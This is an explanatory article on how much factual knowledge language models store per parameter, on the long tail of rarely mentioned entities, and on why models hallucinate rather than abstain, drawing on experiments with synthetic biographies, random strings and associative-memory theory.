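# How much factual knowledge language models can store, and whether they know what they lack

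## Facts, parameters and the long tail

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. It computes these probabilities using parameters, which are numbers set during training and then fixed while people use the model. Small models have about a hundred million parameters, and the largest have more than a trillion. If someone asks a model where a minor chemist was born, and the model has no search engine, the answer has to come from its parameters. Researchers call what a model can answer this way its parametric knowledge.

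A model with a fixed number of parameters can store only a limited amount of information, while the supply of facts about people, places and organisations is practically endless, so some facts will be left out. This raises the questions of how much factual knowledge a model of a given size can store, and whether it can detect when a question concerns something it has not stored. Storage capacity and this ability can vary independently. A small model might decline every question about facts it lacks, while a huge one might answer every question, rightly or wrongly.

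Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the words that actually came next more probable. This process doesn't single out facts, so a birthplace enters the parameters only because it makes some text easier to predict. Post-training then uses example answers and ratings of answers to turn the text-predictor into an assistant. Most of the model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, while post-training mainly shapes how it responds, including whether it ever abstains (says that it does not know). Developers can also supply information from outside the parameters through retrieval, in which software fetches documents from a search engine or database for the model to read before it answers.

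### One question, followed through a model

The correct completion of "Pietro Mennea was born in the town of" is "Barletta". Mennea was an Italian sprinter, famous in Italy but little known elsewhere. To complete the sentence, a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, but a rare name breaks into several. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, list the tokens of this name as Piet, ro, Men and nea. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table.

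The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention carries information between positions, so the vector at "nea" can include information from the "Piet", "ro" and "Men" before it. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector accumulates information with each layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

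If training stored the birthplace in the model's parameters, the first token of "Barletta" gets a high probability. If not, the probability spreads over Rome, Naples, Bari and other plausible places. The output is still an Italian town, because the program doesn't consult a table of birthplaces, where a lookup could come back empty.

Geva and colleagues traced how the right answer emerges in two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers). They translated the vector at the last token of a subject's name into the 50 vocabulary words it pointed to most strongly, and counted how many of those occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share was about 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J for the plain average of the name's starting vectors, and rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. The list for the American footballer Joe Montana included "football", "NFL"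 and "quarterback". Early feed-forward layers added most of this information about the subject. Information from the rest of the sentence, which specifies the kind of fact wanted, then reached the final position, and attention in the upper layers extracted the matching attribute from the name's vector. Blocking attention from the final position to the name in those layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The researchers studied only questions that the models answered correctly, and found this kind of extraction in about 70% of them.

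A slightly earlier idea suggests why feed-forward layers might supply facts. These layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard model, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that each one can be read as a memory with keys and values. The layer computes f(x·Kᵀ)·V. It compares the incoming vector x with every row of the matrix K (the keys), uses the function f to suppress poor matches, and outputs a sum of the rows of V (the values), weighted by how well their keys matched. The team sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 text snippets that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as text about television shows or phrases ending in a time range.

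A layer combines many memories to make a prediction, rather than keeping each fact in its own place. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of its individual memories' top predictions. Later theory explains why sharing parameters between facts helps. According to Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, accounts that give each fact its own neuron predict much less storage than real models achieve. Their own construction superimposes all the facts in the same parameters. Looking up one fact then returns its value plus a little interference from all the others, called cross-talk. In the idealised case of evenly spread vectors, the right value beats its nearest rival by at least 1 − C·√(F·log F / (m·d)), where F is the number of facts, m·d is proportional to the layer's parameter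 count and C is a constant. This guaranteed margin shrinks as the layer stores more facts, unless its parameter count also grows.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate parameter counting. Each layer contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model has a total parameter count and a much smaller active count.

### Why a founding year takes up room

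*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) defines a fact as an entity, an attribute and a value. Its example is the founding year, 2014, of Hackergame, a hacking contest at the University of Science and Technology of China. A model that has learned arithmetic can multiply two numbers it has never seen together, but no similar skill lets it work out the year from the contest's name. It has either stored the year or has to guess.

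The storage a value needs is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one year among 500 equally likely ones takes about nine such questions, each halving the remaining range, since log₂ 500 ≈ 8.97. A birthday carries about 8.5 bits and a random decimal digit about 3.3.

General knowledge reduces the memory needed to store a fact but doesn't eliminate it. Knowing that a hacking contest cannot be much older than the personal computer narrows its starting year to perhaps 50 possibilities, which takes between five and six bits to specify. Some facts can also be derived from others, as a stored birth year gives the decade and century with no extra memory. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) state the general rule in *The Cost of Compression*, which is that only independent facts take up memory, however many questions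 each of them answers. However, nine bits cover only the year itself, and linking it to the right contest takes additional memory.

A model's bits per parameter is the number of bits it has stored about its training data divided by its number of parameters. Published estimates range from about 2 to 3.6, so storing a founding year takes the equivalent of three to five parameters.

### The long tail

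A model with limited capacity is more likely to store some facts than others, because text mentions some entities constantly and most hardly ever. A common approximation is Zipf's law, under which the nth most mentioned entity gets 1/n as many mentions as the first. Suppose a collection of text mentions a million entities, and the top one a million times. The tenth then gets 100,000 mentions, the thousandth 1,000, the hundred-thousandth ten, and the last a single one. About 750 entities get half of all the mentions. The bottom 900,000 share 16%, and none of them is mentioned more than ten times. These rarely mentioned entities are called the long tail.

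Real distributions can be steeper. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, ranked some 65,000 topics by frequency in the scholarly literature and found that the frequency of the nth topic is proportional to 1/n^1.23. On that curve, the thousandth topic gets about one mention for every 4,900 of the first. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, sorted the titles in the film database IMDb by number of user votes. The top 767 titles received a third of all votes, the next 4,113 received another third, and the remaining 7.5 million, 99.94% of the database, shared the rest.

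How well a model knows a fact depends on its exposures to it, where an exposure is one occurrence of the fact during training, in any wording. Exposures are hard to count because the wording varies. A sentence about the Buffalo Bills may call them "Buffalo" or just "the team", and a search for the full name misses it. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled every mention in the English Wikipedia by what it refers to, and found 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities. For web-scale data, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents that name both halves of a fact, such as Dante and Florence for the poet's birthplace. This method is rougher, since a hand check found that only about 60% of such documents had anything relevant to a question about the fact, but it was good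 enough to show that models answer less accurately as the count falls.

Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers often estimate a model's exposure to an entity from a popularity proxy, such as views of the entity's Wikipedia page. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) tested this proxy against actual exposure in the OLMo models' 7.4 trillion training tokens, which are public. Across 2,000 entities, page views and exposure had an average rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. The sample combined the most and least mentioned entities of each type and left out the middle, which inflates the correlation. Among the least mentioned entities alone, it was 0.10. Some drop is to be expected when all the entities compared are obscure. Even so, page views can separate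 the famous from the obscure but are a very weak guide to which of two obscure people a model has read more about.

### Four reasons for a wrong answer

Suppose a model places Mennea's birth in Naples. The error looks the same whatever caused it, though the remedies differ.

Perhaps no training document gave his birthplace. The training data also lacks anything that happened after the developer collected it. More parameters would not help with facts missing from the data, but more training text might, and retrieval would.

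Or the fact was in the data and too little of it stayed behind. Wang and colleagues separate this case from the last one with a formula. Imagine N possible questions, each with K equally likely answers. A learner sees the answers to M of them and has B bits to keep them in. Its error rate over all the questions is then at least

(M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

where δ(B/M) is the smallest error achievable when each fact gets B/M bits. The part after the plus sign comes from guessing at facts never seen, and the part before it from facts seen but stored too coarsely. With ten possible answers a fact needs 3.3 bits, so 160 bits hold 48 facts exactly. Spread the same 160 bits over 100 facts and the error on facts the learner has seen is already more than a quarter, against 90% on those it has not. The model assumes answers without any pattern, which makes it a worst case. But the effect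 showed up in practice when the team taught invented facts to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, through a small add-on of trainable parameters: errors on the taught facts rose as their number grew, and a larger add-on put off the rise. Nor is storage permanent. Gottesman and colleagues found that a model with a billion parameters lost some facts in the course of training that it had earlier answered correctly, even very frequent ones.

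In other cases the parameters contain the fact but the question doesn't elicit it, and adding parameters is a poor way to fix that. A model may complete a passage about the band Oasis with the name of the club where they first played, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at that club. Researchers call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one favourable context, and recalled if the model can produce it in answer to an ordinary question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that the leading models encoded 95–98% of them but could not recall 25–33% without first working through intermediate steps.

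None of these causes explains why a model names a town when "I don't know" would have been correct. A further cause, which can accompany any of the others, is that the model guesses when it lacks a usable answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to give it only if known. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Confident wrong answers like these to factual questions are called hallucinations.

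How often a model guesses is separate from how much it has stored. Sun and colleagues gave models from 2023 some 18,000 questions and allowed "unsure" as an answer. ChatGPT got 20% right and Meta's LLaMA-33B 18%. ChatGPT answered another 14% wrongly and did not answer the rest, whereas LLaMA-33B was wrong on 80%. The hallucination rate, meaning the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, was 18% for ChatGPT and 98% for LLaMA-33B. (Sun and colleagues use the same term for wrong answers as a share of all questions.) They suspect that post-training made the difference.

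To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a measure of confidence that tracks its chance of being right. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the model's accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. With no information about Kalai's birthday, such a model would have given any particular date a confidence of about 1 in 365.

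## How the storage limit is measured

To measure how much a model has stored, researchers need to know how much information its training data contained. Nobody knows this for web text, where facts repeat, overlap and follow from one another. Benchmark scores are little help either. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gives the example of two of Meta's LLaMA models. The one with 70 billion parameters scored 63.6% on a test of world knowledge and the one with 7 billion scored 48.9%, but that doesn't mean the larger model holds only 1.3 times as much knowledge. To get a number, researchers therefore generate random data, whose information content they can calculate exactly, and train models on that alone.

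Experimenters then calculate how much of the information the parameters store, using a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a piece of text the probability p, a standard compression method called arithmetic coding can use the model to encode that text in about −log₂ p bits. Suppose a person's birth city is one of 200. Specifying it from scratch takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. If a trained model gives the right city a probability of one half, specifying it takes only one bit, so the parameters store the other 6.6. If the model gives the right city a probability of 1 in 200, the parameters store nothing about it. Training already minimises the code length, since a model's loss is the average of −log p over the tokens it has to predict. Experimenters can therefore calculate the number of stored bits from the loss, without asking the model any questions.

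### Synthetic biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li wrote a program that generates fictional people. Each person gets one of 160 million possible names and a set of details, which the program draws at random and independently of one another.

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
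| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The program then writes a short biography, with sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." It has 50 templates for each attribute and shuffles the order of the sentences, so the same person almost never gets the same text twice. The biography also mentions the city where the person works, but the employer determines the city, so it adds no information.

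For a model with P parameters that has trained on N people, the number of bits per parameter is

R = [N · log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N · log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

where N₀ is the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible combinations of details, about 2.1 × 10¹⁴. The losses p₁ and p₂ are the model's average losses, in natural logarithms, on a whole name and on a person's whole set of details. A model that guesses the details at random has p₂ = ln S₀, which makes the second term zero. One that gives every detail with certainty has p₂ = 0 and gets the full 47.6 bits per person. The loss on names cannot fall to zero, because nothing in the data reveals whose biography comes next. The best a model can do is to give each of the N names it has seen an equal chance, which earns log₂(N₀/N) bits per person for having learned which names exist. Words that carry no facts, such as "received mentorship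 and guidance from", don't enter the formula at all.

This is a lower bound on what the parameters contain, and the proof works by counting. A model can reproduce many different random datasets only if each leads to a different setting of its parameters, so there must be at least as many settings as datasets it can tell apart. The data has to be random for this to work, since a designer could build any one fixed dataset into the architecture and store it with no parameters at all. The general theorem covers K attributes whose values consist of C chunks each, where every chunk comes from a list of D possibilities and is L tokens long, in a vocabulary of T tokens. If 𝒲 is the set of all possible parameter settings, then, leaving out smaller terms,

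log₂|𝒲| ≥ N · log₂((N₀ − N) / e^p₁) + N·K · log₂(D^C / e^p₂) + K·D · log₂((T^L − D) / (D · e^p₃))

p₂ is the loss on one attribute's value, and p₃ is the loss on the first chunk of that value. The third term is for learning which values are possible. The biography formula leaves this term out, as if the model already had the lists of cities and universities.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people, until each fact had appeared 1,000 times. The best models stored at least 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, whatever their depth and width, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly everything when the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. The maximum also stayed above 2 in tests with 1 to 50 artificial attributes and 10 to 10,000 possible values per chunk. It dropped to about 1 when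 each fact appeared only 100 times.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can hold 200 million bits. Each person takes 47.6 bits, so that is enough for 4.2 million people. Learning which names exist takes about five more bits per person, which lowers the number to 3.8 million. At 1.8 bits per parameter, the rate that allowed nearly perfect recall, it is 3.4 million.

By the same rule, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. They estimate that the two sources contain 20.5 billion words, so the comparison assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. Nobody has measured that figure, which makes the comparison much less certain than the measurement of storage capacity.

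The formula counts stored bits, but a model with a low loss on biographies can't necessarily answer questions about them. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?", and then asked about the other half. The models answered almost as accurately as they had completed the original biographies, and accuracy dropped by about a sixth only in models right at the limit. This result depended on varying the wording of the biographies. When each person had one fixed biography, models still stored close to 2 bits per parameter, but the same researchers had found earlier that models can use almost none of the knowledge learned from such data to answer questions.

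The result also depends on which parameters one counts. Allen-Zhu and Li left out the vectors for tokens that never occur in the biographies, which reduced the count for the smallest standard GPT-2 model from 124 million to 88 million. Counting all 124 million would lower a result of 2 bits per parameter to 1.4. The difference is smaller in larger models, where these vectors make up a smaller share of the parameters.

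### Random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, set out to measure memorization in general, whether of facts or anything else. They first had to separate it from skill. A model that outputs the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have seen that line in training, or it may be able to do the multiplication. They call the information a model holds about its particular training data, beyond what it has learned about the process that produced the data, *unintended memorization*:

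mem = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify something. X is the dataset, Θ is a description of the process that generated it, and Θ̂ is the trained model. The formula compares the number of bits needed to specify the dataset given only the description with the number needed given both the description and the trained model.

Entropy is an average over many possible datasets, but in practice there is one model and one dataset. The team therefore switched to the length of the shortest encoding of each string, which it estimated with arithmetic coding. To calculate how many bits of a string were memorized, the team took the string's encoded length under a reference model, which stands in for Θ, and subtracted its encoded length under either the trained model or the reference model, whichever predicts the string better. The result is zero if the trained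 model does no better than the reference.

With random strings, the reference is known exactly. Each string in the main experiment had 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. The strings have no grammar to learn, and none helps to predict another, so a model that can encode one of its training strings in 200 bits must have stored 504 bits about it. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) used the same method and confirmed that it doesn't count bits a model hasn't stored. On strings the models had never seen, the method measured less than a quarter of a bit per string.

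Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings. Each model memorized small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off. The team took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits (3.65 per parameter), enough for about 35,600 complete strings. A line fitted across model sizes gave 3.64 bits per parameter, though individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9.

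These models used 16 bits to represent each parameter. When the team repeated the experiment with 32 bits, average capacity rose only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits evidently store nothing about the data. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound on what the architecture could hold, because training isn't guaranteed to find the best possible parameters. On the two largest datasets, the total stored was still below the plateau when training stopped.

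When trained on ordinary web text, models memorized individual passages until they approached their capacity. With still more data, unintended memorization fell and the models got better at predicting text they hadn't seen. This definition counts anything the reference model also predicts as generalization, which could include a fact as common as the capital of France. The method therefore measures a model's total storage well, but it doesn't count the facts a model learns from real text.

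### Why one method gives 2 and the other 3.6

The string experiment gives credit for partial memorization. A string that the model shortens from 704 bits to 352 contributes 352 bits, although the model would have practically no chance of reproducing it. Capacity is the highest total over all dataset sizes, which tends to come from models that have stored a lot of material incompletely. For example, Tan and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a frozen model, with 550,000 parameters. On 1,600 strings it stored 93% of the information, or 1.9 bits per parameter. On 3,200 strings it stored only 54%, but this gave a higher reading of 2.2 bits per parameter. The biography formula also gives credit for partial knowledge, but Allen-Zhu and Li checked separately that models could recall the facts and answer questions about them.

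The data differs too. A model trained on biographies has to learn how the sentences work and which parts of them are facts, and the formula doesn't count that learning. When Allen-Zhu and Li had the language model LLaMA 2 write the biographies, the ratio dropped slightly, which they attributed to irrelevant details that LLaMA 2 had added.

Training time may explain part of the gap. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings in each, so each string in a set of 35,600 was repeated more than 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each fact in the biographies. Tan and colleagues found that measured storage keeps rising with training, but more and more slowly. A model with 2.2 million parameters, all trainable, stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000.

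Both numbers depend on the experimental set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the string method to random labels and found a capacity of only 0.78 bits per parameter, though total capacity still grew in proportion to model size. Tan and colleagues found that adapters of nearly equal size stored 3.06 bits per parameter when attached to the feed-forward parts of a model and 2.03 when attached to its attention parts. In another test, they attached an adapter to a frozen network with random parameters, and it stored just 0.71 bits per parameter. The network's outputs were too weak to make any token more than about 2% likely. Adding one trainable number that scaled up the outputs raised the figure to 3.23. In each set-up, storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the amount stored per parameter depends on the data, the training and the position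 of the parameters in the network.

### Why storage should be proportional to parameters

A simple mathematical model of memory explains the straight line. An *associative memory* stores pairs of vectors in a matrix. To store Pietro Mennea's birthplace, take a vector e that stands for "Mennea, birthplace" and a vector u that stands for "Barletta", multiply them to form the matrix u·eᵀ, and add it to the matrices for all other facts. The sum is W. Multiplying W by the vector for fact j gives

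W·eⱼ = uⱼ·(eⱼᵀeⱼ) + Σ uᵢ·(eᵢᵀeⱼ), summed over all other facts i

The first part is the right answer, and the rest is the cross-talk that limits Garcia and colleagues' construction. If all the input vectors are at right angles to each other, the cross-talk is zero, but only d such vectors fit into d dimensions, so a matrix with d² parameters would store just d facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that with random vectors, which overlap slightly, the cross-talk mostly cancels out and the matrix can store a number of facts proportional to d², apart from logarithmic factors.

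*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact limit for random vectors. When n is large, a d × d matrix can retrieve all n associations if d² is greater than 2n·ln n, and no matrix can if d² is smaller. The logarithm arises because the right answer must outscore every wrong one. The right answer scores about 1, while each wrong answer has a random score with a typical size of √n/d. Any single wrong answer is unlikely to outscore the right one, but the highest of n wrong scores is about √(2n·ln n)/d, which reaches 1 at the limit. For d = 1,000, the formula gives about 46,000 associations, compared with 1,000 for vectors at right angles.

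The matrix's storage limit in bits is proportional to its number of parameters, even though the logarithm makes the number of facts grow more slowly than the number of parameters. This is because each fact carries more information when there are more possible answers. Picking one of n answers takes log₂ n bits, so at the limit the matrix stores n·log₂ n bits in 2n·ln n parameters. That is 1/(2·ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per parameter, however large the matrix is.

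Nichani and colleagues extended the argument to a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. This transformer can recall every fact if either layer's parameter count is proportional to the number of facts, again up to logarithmic factors. This fits a result of Allen-Zhu and Li, who removed all feed-forward layers from their models and still measured about 2 bits per parameter at 1,000 exposures. Attention layers can evidently store facts too, even if feed-forward layers store many of them in ordinary models.

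Garcia and colleagues proved that if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, a model of any design needs a number of parameters at least proportional to K·log V to store any possible assignment of V values to K keys. Their feed-forward construction matches that growth rate. In experiments, an earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as Garcia and colleagues' best variant to store the same number of facts. Theory therefore explains why storage grows linearly with parameter count much better than it explains how much each parameter stores.

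Training may not find a good set of parameters even when one exists. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied the early steps of training in a one-layer transformer that must pick out one relevant token from a sequence and recall its label. With short sequences, training reached the best possible growth rate. With long ones, the model needed either more parameters or more examples than storage alone would require, because irrelevant tokens obscured the signal.

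### Does capacity grow exponentially?

In October 2026, new experiments appeared to contradict the linear rule. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* that the number of facts a model can memorize grows exponentially with its dimension, the length of the vectors it works with. They suggest that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates implied.

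Their facts consist of a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France", with objects drawn at random. There were three relations and up to 16,640 entities, which makes 49,920 facts. For each dataset, the team searched for the smallest one-layer model that recalled every fact, trying many training settings and showing each fact up to 40,000 times. The smallest workable dimension d for N facts closely followed

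d = 2.756 · ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

When the number of facts grew about a thousandfold, from 45 to 49,920, the dimension rose only from about 3 to 19. A statistical test rejected a straight line and a power law as fits to this growth, but did not reject a logarithmic curve.

A simple counting bound limits what any such result can mean. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(P·b) possible settings, and each setting produces one complete set of answers. If each of N questions has n possible answers, there are n^N possible sets of answers. A model that can learn any of them must therefore satisfy

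P·b ≥ N · log₂ n

For the largest dataset, the right-hand side is 49,920 × 14.02, or about 700,000 bits. The attention and feed-forward layers of the model that memorized it have only 4,617 parameters. Even at 32 bits each, these could hold at most 148,000 bits, so most of the facts must be stored elsewhere.

The uncounted parameters are in the embedding table, which holds one vector for every token. Basareh and colleagues gave each entity its own token, so the table grew by a row with every new entity. In the largest model, it had 16,643 rows of 19 numbers each, or about 316,000 parameters. The team's breakdown shows the effect of counting them.

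| Facts | Smallest dimension (average of three runs) | Share of parameters in embedding table | Bits per parameter, without table | Bits per parameter, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

With every parameter included, storage levels off at around 2.2 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result. A linear rule predicts the logarithmic curve in this set-up. Each new entity adds three facts of log₂ n bits each, and its row in the table has d numbers to store them, so the dimension d has to grow with the logarithm of n to keep the bits per parameter constant. The number of facts and the number of parameters therefore both grow exponentially with d.

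The experiments with deeper models fit the same rule. At a fixed dimension of 8, going from one layer to 16 raised the largest memorizable dataset from 730 facts to 4,850, less than a 16-fold increase. But most of the parameters in the shallow models are in the table, so the parameter count also grew less than 16-fold. When all parameters are counted, capacity is between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter at every depth tested.

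In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) explain how a tiny network can recall so many facts. In their construction, each subject's vector contains all its attributes, and the feed-forward layer only selects the one that the question asks for. This design needs about as many parameters in total as designs that keep facts in the layers. Training produced similar solutions. In one test, they froze a trained feed-forward layer, invented a new set of facts and wrote these into the subjects' vectors. The layer then answered many questions about the new facts without further training, which it could not have done if it had held the old facts itself.

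They also ran the opposite test, freezing the embedding table at random values so that it could not store anything. The required dimension no longer grew logarithmically with the number of facts. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of facts if the feed-forward layer had a fixed width, and with the square root of that number if the layer's width grew with the dimension. In both cases, the number of trainable parameters in the layers grew about linearly with the number of facts.

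Basareh and colleagues cite some theoretical results showing that about √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. Nichani and colleagues point out that each parameter in these constructions needs about √N bits, so the total is still about N bits. A million facts would take a thousand parameters with a thousand bits each, and no one trains models with numbers that long.

The exponential result also doesn't carry over to ordinary language models, which build names from a fixed vocabulary, so adding a person doesn't add a row of parameters. Basareh and colleagues ran one experiment with smaller vocabularies. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 and went from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. The smallest workable dimension rose from 6 to 45 because more of the storage had to move from the shrinking table to the layers. The total was again about 2 bits per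 parameter, 2.2 at one end of the range and 1.8 at the other. The team acknowledges that this doesn't test whether the logarithmic law would hold with a table of fixed size.

Geva and colleagues found that in real models, the layers have to build up the information about an entity. In five language models, Ravfogel and colleagues used a simple linear formula to predict a person's attributes from the vector at the end of the name. On a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first, the average score was 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually between half and four fifths of the way through the network. The parameters of the layers that add this information count towards the total.

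The experiments show that the slope can vary. Basareh and colleagues repeated their search with a newer architecture, OLMo-3, which memorized 6,240 facts at a dimension of 6 instead of 14. Even if OLMo-3 uses separate tables for input and output, it stored about 2.7 bits per parameter, which is more than GPT-2 but far below the 16 bits available.

They also show that a poorly tuned experiment can easily underestimate capacity. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies had done, the smallest workable dimension grew roughly as N^0.75 instead of logarithmically. The extra width only made up for training that had failed to use the parameters already there.

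## What decides how much of the limit is used

The limit of about 2 bits per parameter comes from models trained only on facts, with each fact repeated a thousand times. In real training text, most entities are mentioned only a few times, among billions of words about other things, and little of the text is encyclopaedic. Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the tokens in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, a family of open models. Under these conditions, models store rare facts far less efficiently than the limit allows.

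### Exposures and junk text

Allen-Zhu and Li's runs with 100 exposures per fact had yielded about 1 bit per parameter. They repeated these runs with junk added to the training text. One token in eight came from biographies of the people the model was meant to learn about, and the rest came from biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people, so large that most of them never appeared. Training ran eight times as long, so the useful facts still got 100 exposures each, but the model stored one-twentieth as much of the useful information.

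The table converts the losses that Allen-Zhu and Li report into approximate bits of useful knowledge per parameter.

| Training text | Exposures of each useful fact | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Useful biographies only | 1,000 | 2 |
| Useful biographies only | 100 | 1 |
| 1 part useful, 7 parts junk | 100 | 0.05 |
| 1 part useful, 7 parts junk | 300 | 0.3 |
| 1 part useful, 7 parts junk | 600 | 0.7 |
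| 1 part useful, 7 parts junk | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Same mix, with a tag on useful text | 100 | 0.5 |
| Same mix, with a tag on useful text | 300 | 1 |
| 1 part useful, 7 parts about the same 1,000 people | 100 | 1 |

The last row shows that dilution alone does no harm. When the other seven parts repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it had without those parts. The damage came from facts that never recurred. A plausible explanation is that junk biographies look exactly like useful ones, so training changes the parameters to learn their details too, which disturbs what the model has already stored.

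The effect of the tag supports this explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token in front of every useful biography, without indicating what it meant. During training, the model could learn that facts after this token tend to recur, and the loss in stored knowledge shrank from 20-fold to twofold. Developers could get a similar effect by starting each web page with its domain name, such as wikipedia.org. The experiment is an extreme case, though, because real junk text rarely has the same style as an encyclopaedia, and a difference in style may already act as a weak tag.

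### The threshold for learning anything

Ordinary web text competes with facts in another way, because it contains much that is worth learning. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed synthetic biographies into educational web pages and varied the biographies' share of the tokens. A 70-million-parameter model trained on a mix with 320,000 biographies learned almost none of them when their share was 25% or less, and its accuracy began to climb only above 30%. When a 410-million-parameter model was trained with four times as many biographies, its accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30%, then reached 80% at a share of 40%.

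At a share of 20%, the smaller model's accuracy was still close to zero after the team trained it 16 times longer, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Lack of room cannot be the reason, because 320,000 biographies at roughly 47 bits each contain about 15 million bits, and the model's 70 million parameters could hold 140 million at the measured limit.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing what a bit of storage gains in different places. Training minimises the average loss over all text, so the best use of a bit is wherever it lowers that average most. Suppose a fact comes up at a fraction f of the positions in the training text. Storing one bit of the fact saves one bit each time it comes up, which lowers the average loss by f. Storing more about web text in general, such as its grammar and common phrases, also lowers the loss, but by less and less as the model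 grows. The loss on web text typically follows a power law, C + A·M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity in bits and the other letters are constants. One additional bit then lowers it by A·α / M^(α+1). If the biographies are a small part of the mix, a fact is worth storing only when

f > A·α / M^(α+1)

All the biographies in the main experiments were equally frequent, so they crossed this line together, which explains the sudden jump. This also explains the contrast with Allen-Zhu and Li's junk data, whose effect more exposures could largely overcome. Biographies of people who never reappear offer no lasting gain, so they slow learning without competing for storage, whereas web text does compete for it.

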